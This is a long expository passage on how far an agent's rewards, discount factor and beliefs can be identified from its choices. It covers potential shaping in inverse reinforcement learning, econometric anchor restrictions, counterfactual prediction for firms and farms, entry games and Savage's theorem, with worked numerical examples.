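Suppose there are two states and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is and "move" takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9, *λ* is 1, and the agent flips a fair coin at every date. Since log 0.5 is −0.69, the formula gives these rewards for two choices of *v*:

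| State and action | Reward if *v* = (0, 0) | Reward if *v* = (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| State 1, move | −0.69 | 9.31 |
| State 2, stay | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| State 2, move | −0.69 | −9.69 |

An agent with the first set of rewards flips a coin because its choices make no difference. An agent with the second set also flips a coin, because the immediate and future effects of each move cancel exactly. Leaving state 1 gives a reward 9 higher than staying, but the agent then starts the next date in a state worth 10 less, which is 9 after discounting by 0.9. Going back gives a reward 9 lower than staying, but the next state is worth 10 more, which is again 9 after discounting.

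The same cancellation holds over whole paths. The second set of rewards adds *v*(*s*) − 0.9 *v*(*s*′) to the first, where *s*′ is the next state. If the agent starts in state 1 and stays there forever, it collects an extra 1 at every date, for a discounted total of 10. If it moves immediately and then stays in state 2, it collects an extra 10 at the first date and nothing afterwards. Every other path from state 1 also adds 10 in total, because each date's −0.9 *v*(*s*′) cancels the next date's discounted +*v*(*s*′), leaving only the value of *v* at the starting state. Since the added total is the same for every path, it can't affect which one the agent chooses.

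Computer scientists call such a change to the reward *potential shaping*. Ng and colleagues described it in 1999 as a way to alter a reward without altering the best behaviour. Kang explains that, for softmax agents with the same transitions and discount factor, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. More data from the same setting would not distinguish between these rewards, although they can imply different behaviour in a new one.

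### Setting one action's payoff to zero

Econometricians had found the same problem earlier. Rust showed in 1994 that choices over time don't identify the reward without further restrictions, and Magnac and Thesmar characterised the ambiguity in 2002. Econometricians usually handle this by setting the payoff of one action in each state, often called the *anchor action*, to zero. This adds *n* restrictions, one for each free value.

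Kang gives the recovery in steps. Write *a*₀ for the anchor action. Since its reward is zero, the formula for the reward becomes

*V*(*s*) = *γ* Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*₀) *V*(*s*′) − *λ* log *π*(*a*₀|*s*).

These *n* linear equations in *n* unknown values have exactly one solution because *γ* is below 1. Once the values are known, the same formula gives the reward of every other action.

Suppose the coin-flipper's true rewards are the second set in the table, and an observer sets the reward for staying to zero in both states. The equation becomes *V* = 0.9*V* + 0.69 in each state, so each state has a value of 6.9. The reward for moving is then −0.69 − 0.9 × 6.9 + 6.9, which is zero. This model reproduces the coin flips perfectly, but the observer wrongly concludes that the agent doesn't care what it does, when the true reward for leaving state 1 is 9 higher than for staying.

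Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that it doesn't limit the behaviour the model can fit, so no record of behaviour can refute it. But it is a stronger assumption than choosing a zero point, which harmlessly adds one constant to every reward. Setting the payoff of staying to zero in both states means assuming that staying in state 1 is exactly as good as staying in state 2.

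Whether that is reasonable depends on the action. In models of firms that enter and leave a market, researchers often set the *scrap value*, what a firm gets for its assets when it leaves, to zero. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that without an assumption like this, an observer can't use firms' choices to separate the scrap value from the cost of entering and the fixed cost of operating. Kalouptsidi avoided the assumption by using outside data on entry costs and scrap values. An observer who has such data can use a measured value as the anchor.

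### Other restrictions on the reward

Computer scientists more often assume that the reward depends on the state alone. A robot might be rewarded for being at its destination, however it turns its wheels. For the coin-flipper, this assumption means that staying and moving must earn the same reward in each state. That forces the two values to be equal, so only constant rewards remain.

Unlike an anchor, the restriction that reward depends only on the state can conflict with the data. With two states and the actions "stay" and "move", an agent with such a reward must choose the action that leads to state 1 equally often in both states. If it chooses "stay" 70% of the time in state 1, it must choose "move" 70% of the time in state 2. If these rates differ, no state-only reward fits the data.

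Even when a state-only reward does fit, it may not be unique. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent could reach either one in a single step from the same starting state, which may be one of the two. States joined by a chain of such links also count as linked. If the outcome of each action is certain, the observer can identify a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. If the agent instead always alternates between two groups of rooms, the observer could raise the rewards in one group by some amount and lower those in the other by that amount divided by *γ*, and the agent would behave as before.

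Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is a popular algorithm designed to separate an agent's reward from the value of future states. It trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's actions from a learner's, and trains the learner to make them harder to distinguish. Kang shows that even perfect training recovers only log *π*(*a*|*s*), which an observer could get by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. Inferring a reward from this requires further assumptions, including that the reward depends only on the state and that actions have deterministic outcomes.

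A known deadline also helps identify rewards. Suppose the two-state agent makes two decisions, gets nothing after the second, and has the same reward function at both dates. Its second choice then depends only on immediate rewards. With the first set of rewards in the table, the agent would still choose each action with equal probability. With the second set, it would leave state 1 more than 99.9% of the time. An observer can use the change in its behaviour in state 1 between the two dates to find the difference in value between the states, and then work out all the rewards up to a constant.

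Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for agents with a known final payoff and a reward that doesn't change over time. The agent must be able to reach every state by a common date, and different action sequences must divide its time among the states in sufficiently varied ways.

### The discount factor

All this assumes that the observer knows how much the agent cares about the future. But the theorem holds for every discount factor *γ*, so an observer who doesn't know *γ* can pick any value and still find rewards that fit the agent's decisions. A firm that often repairs its machines may be patient, or it may care little about the future and find repairs cheap.

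Fixing the payoff of one action, the anchor action, doesn't identify the agent's discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, explain that once this payoff is fixed, each discount factor has exactly one reward function that fits the data. Researchers therefore usually assume a discount factor. According to Hao and colleagues, most studies choose one between 0.9 and 0.99, but studies that estimate it often get a lower number.

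To estimate how much weight an agent gives to the future, a researcher needs something that affects the agent's future payoffs but not its immediate payoff. For example, someone deciding whether to buy a game console today may care about the quality of next year's games, which don't make the console any more fun to play this year. If news about those games changes today's purchases, buyers are giving weight to the future, and the size of the response is evidence of how much. Economists call the assumption that the news doesn't affect the immediate payoff an *exclusion restriction*.

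Abbring and Daljord prove that such a restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, if the observer rules out those very close to 1. The set may have more than one member, although many applied researchers have taken the restriction to be enough to identify the discount factor. In a simplified example, suppose some news raises the expected payoff from an action by 1 at the next date and lowers it by 1 at the date after that. With *λ* = 1, the news changes the log odds of choosing the action by *γ* − *γ*². If the observed change is 0.24, the discount factor could be 0.4 or 0.6.

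The answer is unique for some problems, including those where an action ends the process or resets it, as replacing an engine does. Magnac and Thesmar had earlier proved uniqueness in general, but under a different condition, which compares the total value of two particular sequences of choices. Abbring and Daljord find that condition hard to interpret or check, and note that applied papers often cite the result as if it covered the simpler restriction.

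People may also discount the future unevenly. Someone with *present bias* applies an extra penalty to all future payoffs, on top of the ordinary discount factor. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, written by 2020 and posted in 2025) studies people who correctly foresee their own bias. Without restrictions, their choices again fit any combination of the penalty and the discount factor. Two exclusion restrictions reduce the possible combinations to a finite number.

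In practice, even these two numbers are hard to separate because they have nearly the same effect in the equations. A researcher can estimate their product precisely, but not either one alone. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for behaviour that only present bias would produce. In a classic example from Thaler, people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow also tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Paying to restrict one's own future options would also be evidence of present bias.

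Economic theory can also restrict payoffs. For example, a farmer should earn more from a crop when its market is more profitable, even if the observer knows nothing else about the farmer's payoffs. Hao and colleagues show that assumptions like this can narrow down the discount factor without setting any action's payoff to zero. They studied crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For fields where farmers followed corn with corn about 40% of the time, assuming that payoffs rise with profitability narrowed the discount factor to between 0.681 and 0.848, which is entirely outside the conventional interval.

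Changes in behaviour over time can be informative too. Liu and Lin (2026), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, consider a firm that decides at each date whether to repair a machine. Without a repair, a machine in good condition has a 25% chance of being worn at the next date, and a worn machine a 75% chance of still being worn. A repair lowers both figures by 20 percentage points. The observer sees how often firms repair at three dates, and knows nothing about what happens after the third:

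| Share of machines repaired | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in good condition | 25.15% | 27.19% | 33.63% |
| Worn machines | 57.67% | 60.23% | 67.26% |

For a machine in good condition, the log odds of repair rise by 0.106 between the first two dates and by 0.305 between the last two. The immediate cost and benefit of a repair do not change, so the rises must come from the growing future value of a machine in good condition.

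The observer can work backwards from the later rise, which measures how strong this effect is near the end. Without repairs, half of any difference in condition remains after one period, which reduces 0.305 to 0.153. The option to repair is also becoming more valuable for worn machines than for good ones, which subtracts another 0.020. The earlier rise would therefore have been about 0.132 if firms gave the next date the same weight as the current one. It was 0.106, or 80% of that, so the discount factor is 0.80. The estimate from worn machines is the same.

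Two dates would not have been enough. If firms repaired equally often at every date, any discount factor would fit. With more states, the observer may need more dates. Precise estimates can also require a lot of data. In Liu and Lin's simulations with four states and a true discount factor of 0.8, one of the more informative designs still had a typical error of 0.055 after a million simulated histories.

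These results depend on knowing the distribution of the random payoff shocks, which the choices don't reveal. Abbring and Daljord cite a finding by Norets and Tang that if the distribution could be almost anything, every discount factor from 0 to 1 is again consistent with the choices, even when the researcher has assumed a formula for the payoffs.

### A second agent or a second environment

When the discount factor and transition probabilities are fixed, an observer cannot detect potential shaping from an agent's decisions, because the shaping's immediate and future effects cancel. The effects cancel only for those particular values, so the observer can detect the shaping by watching how an agent with the same reward behaves when the discount factor or transition probabilities are different.

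Suppose a second agent has the same reward function as the coin-flipper but a discount factor of 0.5. If the rewards are the first set in the earlier table, this agent flips a coin too. If they are the second set, leaving state 1 still gives 9 more reward than staying, but the loss of 10 at the next date counts for only 5, so the agent leaves 98% of the time. Its behaviour therefore shows which set is right.

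A change in the environment can also distinguish the two sets of rewards. Suppose the discount factor is again 0.9, but an agent who tries to move succeeds only half the time. With the first set of rewards, the agent still tries to move half the time, while with the second it tries to leave state 1 69% of the time.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result. Write *T* and *γ* for the transitions and discount factor in the first case, and *T̃* and *γ̃* for those in the second. The observer knows all of these and both policies. Each policy gives a formula for the same reward in terms of one unknown value function, and setting the two formulas equal gives *nk* linear equations in 2*n* unknown values. The equations settle the reward up to a constant if the two cases are *value-distinguishing*. This means that whenever two functions *w* and *w̃* satisfy

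*w*(*s*) − *γ* Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *w*(*s*′) = *w̃*(*s*) − *γ̃* Σ *T̃*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *w̃*(*s*′)

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. In words, no potential shaping that changes the reward by more than a constant can go unnoticed in both cases at once.

The condition is easy to check for two agents with different discount factors who can stay or move. Let *D* be the difference between *w* in state 1 and state 2, and *D̃* the same difference for *w̃*. The equations for staying require (1 − *γ*)*D* = (1 − *γ̃*)*D̃*, and those for moving require (1 + *γ*)*D* = (1 + *γ̃*)*D̃*. Because the discount factors differ, both can hold only when *D* and *D̃* are zero, so both functions are constant and the condition holds.

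Not every change of environment is enough. Suppose there are three states, the discount factor stays the same, and the new environment differs only in how often an action leads to state 2 instead of state 3. Potential shaping that gives states 2 and 3 the same potential and state 1 a different one then leaves the agent's behavior unchanged in both environments, because the expected potential of the next state is the same in both.

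The two agents must also share a reward function. If they don't, the equations may have no solution, in which case the observer would at least learn that an assumption is wrong.

Even when the condition holds, the two cases may be too similar to be useful in practice. If the second agent's discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the second set of rewards would make it leave state 1 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the first set. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are this close to having many solutions, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward.

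## Which predictions hold when the objective is not pinned down

As the commuter's choice of roads showed, an observer who can't identify an agent's objective can still make some predictions but not others, so whether the data are good enough depends on what the observer wants to predict.

### Matching the data to the question

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this idea into a general test. Write *D*(*R*) for the unlimited data that an agent with reward function *R* would produce, and *U*(*R*) for the answer an observer would calculate from *R* for some purpose, such as predicting the agent's behaviour on a new road. The data are sufficient for that purpose if, for every pair of reward functions *R*₁ and *R*₂,

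*D*(*R*₁) = *D*(*R*₂) implies *U*(*R*₁) = *U*(*R*₂).

The data determine a prediction when any two rewards that produce the same data give the same prediction. The observer can then use whichever fitting reward is most convenient. If even one such pair gives different predictions, more data of the same kind won't show which is right.

The test also ranks kinds of data. Demonstrations, which are records of the agent's own actions, are one kind. Another comes from asking a person to compare two *trajectories*, sequences of states and actions, and say which is better. For a reward that depends only on the state and action, Skalse and colleagues' results imply the following, leaving aside payoffs in states the agent can't reach:

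| Unlimited data | What stays unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| Choices of a perfect maximiser | Everything except which actions are best |
| Choices of a softmax agent | Potential shaping |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Error-free comparisons of gambles over whole trajectories | The same shaping, and the scale of the reward |
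| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Nothing |

Noisy comparisons can be more informative than error-free ones because the error rate shows how close two trajectories are in value, as it does for a softmax agent's choices. A person who never errs reveals only which trajectory is better. This advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form. If some errors come from inattention, the observer will misjudge the differences in value.

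Finding an optimal policy for the environment that produced the data requires relatively little information about the reward. Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, so a softmax agent's choices are enough, as are most other kinds of data. Error-free comparisons of single trajectories may not be enough when the outcomes of actions are uncertain. If a person ranks trajectory A above B and B above C, the ranking doesn't show whether she would prefer B for certain to a coin toss between A and C, just as the shopper's purchases didn't show whether she would accept a gamble.

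The ranking can change when data are scarce. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared types of feedback in a small gridworld, a grid of squares through which an agent moves. Comparisons left the smallest set of possible rewards when feedback was unlimited, but demonstrations did so when there were only five pieces of feedback, because each demonstration rules out many alternatives.

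### A bonus and a locked door

Whether a prediction holds can depend on what changes, as the coin-flipping agent shows. Its behaviour fitted both a *constant reward* of −0.69 for every action and an *uneven reward*, under which the reward for moving is 9 higher than for staying when the agent is in state 1 and 9 lower when it is in state 2.

Suppose the agent now earns a known bonus of 1 whenever it leaves state 1. Adding the bonus to both rewards doesn't change the difference between them, which is still potential shaping, so both rewards predict the same behaviour. With either reward, the softmax equations give a 63% chance that the agent leaves when it is in state 1. The chance that it leaves state 2 is 61%, since going back to state 1 lets it collect the bonus again.

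Now suppose there is no bonus, but someone locks the door out of state 1, so both actions leave the agent there. With the constant reward, the agent still chooses each action with probability 0.5. With the uneven reward, it chooses "move" with probability of about 0.9999, because it now gets the extra 9 for moving without having to go to the worse state.

The coin flips establish two equations about the reward *f*:

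*f*(1, move) = 10 *f*(1, stay) − 9 *f*(2, stay)

*f*(2, move) = 10 *f*(2, stay) − 9 *f*(1, stay).

Behind the locked door, the log odds of choosing "move" are *f*(1, move) − *f*(1, stay). By the first equation, they equal 9 times the difference between the payoffs for staying in the two states. That difference is 0 for the constant reward and 1 for the uneven one.

### When a counterfactual is identified

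Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, derived a general condition for predicting behaviour without knowing the payoffs. Take one action as a reference, and let the vector *f*₀ list its reward in every state. Let *f*ₐ do the same for another action *a*, and let *T*₀ and *T*ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities for the two actions. An agent's policy then implies

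*f*ₐ = *A* *f*₀ + *b*, where *A* = (*I* − *γT*ₐ)(*I* − *γT*₀)⁻¹.

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The observer knows *A* and can calculate *b* from the policy and the transition probabilities, but does not know *f*₀. The two equations for the coin-flipper are an example, with staying as the reference action and *b* equal to zero.

Suppose a counterfactual multiplies the two reward vectors by known matrices *H*₀ and *H*ₐ, adds known amounts *g*₀ and *g*ₐ, and perhaps alters the transitions, so that *A* becomes *Ã*. The agent's new behaviour determines a new vector *b̃*, which must satisfy

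*H*ₐ*f*ₐ + *g*ₐ = *Ã*(*H*₀*f*₀ + *g*₀) + *b̃*.

Substituting the earlier expression for *f*ₐ gives

*b̃* = (*H*ₐ*A* − *ÃH*₀)*f*₀ + known terms.

The unknown rewards cancel and the new behaviour is identified exactly when *H*ₐ*A* = *ÃH*₀. With more than two actions, the equation must hold for every action other than the reference. A researcher can check it using only the transitions, the discount factor and the proposed change, without first setting any action's payoff to zero.

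A known bonus passes because it does not change *A* or multiply anything. Removing one of the agent's options also passes if everything else stays the same. The locked door fails because it changes *A*.

Percentage changes usually fail too, because the observer doesn't know the payoff being changed. Suppose the payoff for leaving state 1 is multiplied by 1.1. Under the uneven reward, it rises from 9.31 to 10.24, and the agent leaves state 1 62% of the time. Under the constant reward, the payoff is negative, so it falls by 0.07, and the agent leaves only 49% of the time. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that a change passes whatever the transitions are only if it adds known amounts to payoffs, multiplies them all by the same number, or shifts them all equally. Any other change passes only if the transitions happen to have the right form.

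### Firms and farms

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrated the condition with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market where demand is high, medium or low. They set its entry cost at 9, its fixed operating cost at 5.5 and its scrap value at 10. They then estimated these values from the firm's choices under each of two common assumptions, and both estimated models reproduced the choices exactly. Setting the scrap value to zero gave an entry cost of −0.5, as if firms were paid to enter. Setting the fixed cost to zero gave an entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120.

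The table shows each model's prediction of how often a firm outside the market enters when demand is low:

| Change | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry cost cut by 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry cost cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| All demand levels equally likely next period | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
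| Entry cost replaced by that of a more profitable market | 91.4% | 81.7% | 100.0% |

The two subsidies are identical in the true model, where 10% of the entry cost is 0.9. In the model with a negative entry cost, the 10% subsidy is a small tax. In the model with inflated costs, it is so large that the firm repeatedly enters and leaves to collect it.

The prediction for a change in demand holds even though the change alters the transitions, because the researcher has more information than the general condition assumes. The researcher already knows the operating profit at each level of demand, and the firm can't influence demand. The prediction for replacing one market's entry cost with another's does not hold, because neither cost is identified.

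The same problem appeared in data on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. Scott had earlier set part of the payoff from not planting to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared his approach with a version that used resale prices to measure the land's future value, and statistically rejected the zero assumption. Both versions gave the same long-run elasticity of cropland with respect to crop returns, 0.57, so a lasting 10% rise in returns increases cropland by about 6%. This prediction holds under both versions because it involves only the part of the payoff that depends on measured returns, which the data do identify.

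The versions gave opposite predictions for a change resembling a fertiliser tax. Leaving a field unplanted for a year lets the soil recover, so the researchers represented the tax as 10% of the estimated benefit of that break. With the zero assumption, planting appeared to cost $2,584 an acre after a year's break and only $722 without one. This made the estimated benefit negative, so the tax acted as a subsidy and predicted cropland rose by 32%. With resale prices, planting cost $1,119 after a break and $1,229 without one, and predicted cropland fell by 16%. The fall is more plausible, but it relies on land prices matching what the land is worth to its owners.

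### Behaviour and welfare

A government often wants to know who would gain from a change as well as how people would respond. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that working out who would gain takes more information, because a change's effect on behaviour can be identified even when its effect on welfare, measured by the agent's total expected payoff, is not.

An observer can predict an agent's behaviour perfectly without knowing whether a change helps or harms the agent. For example, if all the coin-flipper's payoffs double, it keeps flipping a coin under both the constant and the uneven reward. If the constant reward is correct, an agent in state 1 ends up 6.9 worse off, because all its payoffs were negative and have doubled. If the uneven reward is correct, the same agent ends up 3.1 better off.

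Adding known amounts to payoffs avoids this difficulty. The bonus of 1 for leaving state 1 is worth 2.6 to an agent that starts in state 2, whichever reward is correct. In the firm-entry simulation, all three models imply that cutting the entry cost by 0.9 is worth 5.5 to a firm outside the market when demand is low.

### Transfer from several environments

Skalse and colleagues observe that most kinds of data from a single environment have similar gaps, so combining demonstrations with comparisons may not reduce the ambiguity much. Data from a second environment are more likely to fill those gaps.

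Behaviour reveals more about the reward in some environments than in others. Larian and colleagues built two gridworlds with the same true reward and the same white and grey squares, arranged differently. Every reward that fits the best behaviour in the first layout also fits the best behaviour in the second, but some rewards that fit in the second do not fit in the first. An agent taught in the first layout will therefore behave well in both, while one taught in the second may fail in the first. In general, if a layout never makes an agent trade one feature of the reward against another, no amount of feedback from that layout will show how much each is worth.

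Larian and colleagues used this to design an algorithm that selects environments revealing different trade-offs and then selects feedback within them. They tested it on sets of 50 small gridworlds, holding back 10 in each set. With feedback from only four to seven environments on average, the learned rewards led to optimal behaviour in all the held-back gridworlds. Rewards learned from the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did considerably worse. However, the algorithm relies on a teacher who knows the true reward and can tell which environments will be informative, and an observer studying an unfamiliar agent lacks that knowledge.

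Observing an agent in several environments may still not identify its reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no number of environments is enough if the state includes something that changes independently of the agent and everything else, such as the weather. If an agent enjoys sunny days more than rainy ones regardless of what it does, its choices will never reveal that preference. This matters for measuring the agent's welfare, but it doesn't prevent the observer from predicting what the agent will do.

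Suppose an observer has watched agents with the same reward in two environments and wants to predict behaviour in a third. Rolland and colleagues found that every reward that fits the behaviour in the first two predicts the same behaviour in the third if and only if watching an agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

The observer can check this without visiting the third environment. Each environment has *n* unknown values, one per state, and a set of linear equations linking them to the shared reward. The *rank* is the number of independent equations. Predictions transfer if adding the third environment raises the rank by exactly *n*, because the extra equations then determine only the new environment's values. The locked door fails this test when the observer has seen only the original environment, because the agent's behaviour behind the door would reveal the difference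 in payoffs between the two states.

In one simulation, agents crossed a grid while a random wind pushed them around. The behaviour of four agents facing different wind patterns was not enough to identify the reward, but it was enough to predict the best policy under a new pattern. In another simulation, a firm chose how much to invest while its productivity varied at random. Two environments, with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, gave equations of rank 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward but sufficient to predict the firm's investment at a volatility of 0.6. Both simulations used exact transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in estimated probabilities can change the rank, and they give a stricter test that allows for such errors.

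Their results also assume that the payoff from an action in a given state is the same in every environment. This is wrong if the payoff depends on the action's outcome. Suppose a fishing trip has an even chance of a good catch. An angler who values a good catch at 10 and an empty net at −10 gets 0 on average, as does an angler who doesn't care about the catch. If fish become more plentiful and the chance rises to 80%, the average payoff rises to 6 for the angler who cares and stays at 0 for the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that when payoffs can depend on outcomes, demonstrations place no limit on the average payoff of any action whose odds have changed.

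### Acting on a set of possible rewards

An engineer may have to deploy a machine in a new environment even though the demonstrations fit many rewards that imply different behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare several ways to proceed.

The simplest approach is to pick any reward that fits and plan with it. This works well if the chosen reward is right, but an engineer who picks the wrong one gets no warning. Behind the locked door, an engineer who picked the uneven reward would make the machine always choose "move". If the true reward were its mirror image, under which "stay" yields 9 more than "move", the machine would get 9 less at every date than it would by staying.

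A cautious engineer could instead minimise the largest possible loss. If both the uneven reward and its mirror image are possible, choosing each action half the time limits the average loss to 4.5 per date. This method needs a limit on the size of the rewards, because otherwise the possible loss is infinite. Lazzati and Metelli add that the method can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute.

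Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss over the rewards that fit. This is the same as planning with the average of those rewards, which they call the *centroid*. The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. A common choice is to give equal weight to all rewards with payoffs between −1 and 1, but they prove that this can favour some policies over others before the observer has seen any behaviour. They propose limiting the values of states and the differences in value between actions instead, so that each policy gets equal weight in the original environment.

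With these weights, the average for a softmax agent is log *π*(*a*|*s*), up to harmless rescaling. This is the reward an observer gets by setting the value of every state to zero. The state values cancel in the average because the set of possible values is symmetric, with a matching negative for each positive value.

The formula makes the average easy to estimate, but it also makes the machine mostly repeat the expert's actions. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, the new environment reversed the controls, so that the action for moving right moved the agent left. The machine still chose the same actions as the expert in the squares the expert had visited. If the expert had been trying to reach a particular square, this could take the machine in the wrong direction. The average is a reasonable compromise when nothing else is known, but it isn't evidence of what the expert wanted.

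An observer who doesn't have to choose an action can report the whole range of predictions. Behind the locked door, the probability of "move" could be anything between 0 and 1. If the observer has reason to believe that the payoffs for staying in the two states differ by at most 0.1, the log odds lie between −0.9 and 0.9, and the probability between 29% and 71%. Reporting the range shows how much the prediction depends on that belief. Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite a 2020 follow-up that extends their analysis to partially identified counterfactuals. A later section discusses bounds from causal models.

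A wide range of predictions can still support a decision if the same option is best under every reward in the set. If the best option depends on the reward, the observer needs better data or a reason to give some rewards more weight. Testing how accurate these predictions are when circumstances actually change requires field data.

### Games

Predictions are harder when several agents respond to one another. A firm's decision to enter a market depends on its own payoffs and on what it expects its rivals to do. Economists usually assume an *equilibrium*, in which each firm's expectations are correct and no firm would gain by acting differently. There may be more than one equilibrium, so an observer who knows every firm's payoffs still might not be able to predict which firms will enter.

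Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a small market. A firm that enters alone earns 2, but if both enter, each loses 1. In one equilibrium only the first firm enters, and in another only the second does. In a third, each enters with probability 2/3, so both enter 4/9 of the time and neither does 1/9 of the time.

Suppose each firm loses 1 when both enter. With a subsidy of 1.5 per entrant, each firm would earn at least 0.5 by entering whatever the other did, so the only equilibrium is for both to enter. But past data may show only that the loss from competing is between 1 and 2. If it is 2, a firm that competes still loses 0.5 after the subsidy, and there are again several equilibria. The prediction then depends on two unknowns, the size of the loss and which equilibrium the firms play.

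Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, developed a method that finds all the equilibrium outcomes for each payoff in the identified set and how likely they are, given the factors the researcher can't observe. It then collects the results for all the payoffs and allows for sampling error. It can predict firms' profits as well as their decisions. Kline and Tamer applied it to airlines' decisions about which markets to serve, where the outcomes included the probability that no airline would serve a market.

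Ruling out random strategies would narrow the predictions, but some games have no equilibrium without them. Suppose three firms are arranged in a ring and each profits from entering only if the next one stays out. If the first enters, the second must be out, so the third must be in. But the third profits only if the first is out. Assuming the first firm stays out leads to a similar contradiction.

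Games that continue over time add another difficulty, because a firm's choices reflect only its average payoff across what its rival might do. Suppose the rival is in the market half the time. A firm that earns 4 without competition and 0 with it averages 2, the same as a firm that always earns 2. If the rival is instead in the market 80% of the time, the first firm's average falls to 0.8, while the second firm's stays at 2.

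Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, show how much the rival's behaviour must vary for a researcher to identify a firm's payoffs. If there are *M* states and the effect of rivals on payoffs in each state involves *K* separate numbers, the researcher must observe at least (*MK* − 1)/(*M* − 1) different rival policies, rounded up. With two states and a single rival that is either in or out, the minimum is three policies. If payoffs can depend on the rival's action in any way, the researcher also needs at least two different sets of transition probabilities, because potential shaping is undetectable with only one. Once the payoffs are identified up to a constant, the researcher can predict the firm's best response to any rival policy, but not its absolute welfare. To predict what the rival will do after a change, the researcher also needs the rival's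 payoffs and may have to choose between equilibria.

Meeting these minimum numbers may still leave the payoffs very poorly measured. Rival entry rates of 50%, 50.1% and 50.2% count as three different policies, but they are so similar that the researcher would need an enormous sample. If the effect of one rival doesn't depend on what others do, reducing the variation in rivals' behaviour by a factor of ten requires about 100 times as much data. An effect that arises only when two rivals are both present requires about 10,000 times as much.

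Liu and Lin examined 241 American air routes served by both American Airlines and Southwest. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, so the data contained little evidence of how American behaves without it. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest on American's payoffs had a margin of uncertainty 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed behaviour varied over a range of 8.9 units. Narrowing the uncertainty to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

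## Separating preferences from beliefs and mistakes

The results so far mostly assume that the observer knows what the agent believes and how it turns its aims into actions. When the agent is a person, the observer usually knows neither and has to infer preferences, beliefs and mistakes from the same record of choices.

### A strong wish or a strong expectation

A woman takes an umbrella to work on a cloudy morning. Suppose she puts the inconvenience of carrying it at 1, the value of staying dry in a shower at *b*, and the probability of rain at *p*. She takes the umbrella if *pb* is greater than 1. She may think rain has a 10% chance and hate getting wet (*b* = 20), or think it has an 80% chance and mind only a little (*b* = 2.5). In both cases *pb* is 2, so she takes the umbrella. If the umbrella were heavier on some days than on others, an observer could work out *pb* from her choices,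 but not *p* or *b* separately.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. The person may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. These explanations lead to different predictions. Someone with a false belief might stop after reading the evidence, while someone who wants the side effects would keep taking the drug.

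Competing explanations of the same action can even involve opposite wishes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example from poker. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only with four tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose.

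### What Savage's theorem assumes

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out conditions under which choices separate beliefs from preferences. His method keeps the prize the same and changes the event it depends on. If a person would rather have a ticket that pays 100 if it rains than one that pays 100 if it stays dry, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. An observer can estimate her probability of rain from her choices between the rain ticket and tickets on a roulette wheel. Once the observer knows her probabilities, her choices between different prizes reveal her utilities.

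Savage's theorem applies to people whose choices satisfy a list of consistency conditions. For example, if two options give the same result when it rains, that result must not affect the choice between them, and the person must rank prizes in the same order whatever the weather. If a person meets all the conditions, there is exactly one set of probabilities and one utility function (apart from the choice of zero point and unit) under which she always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

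This uniqueness also depends on assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. The consistency conditions require only that prizes keep the same ranking in every state. Suppose a farmer thinks rain has a 25% chance, but rain would ruin her crop, so money would be worth three times as much to her if it rained. A ticket that pays 100 if it rains is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 to her, and a ticket that pays 100 if it stays dry is worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so she is indifferent between them. Her choices meet all of Savage's conditions, and someone using his method would conclude that she gives rain a 50% chance.

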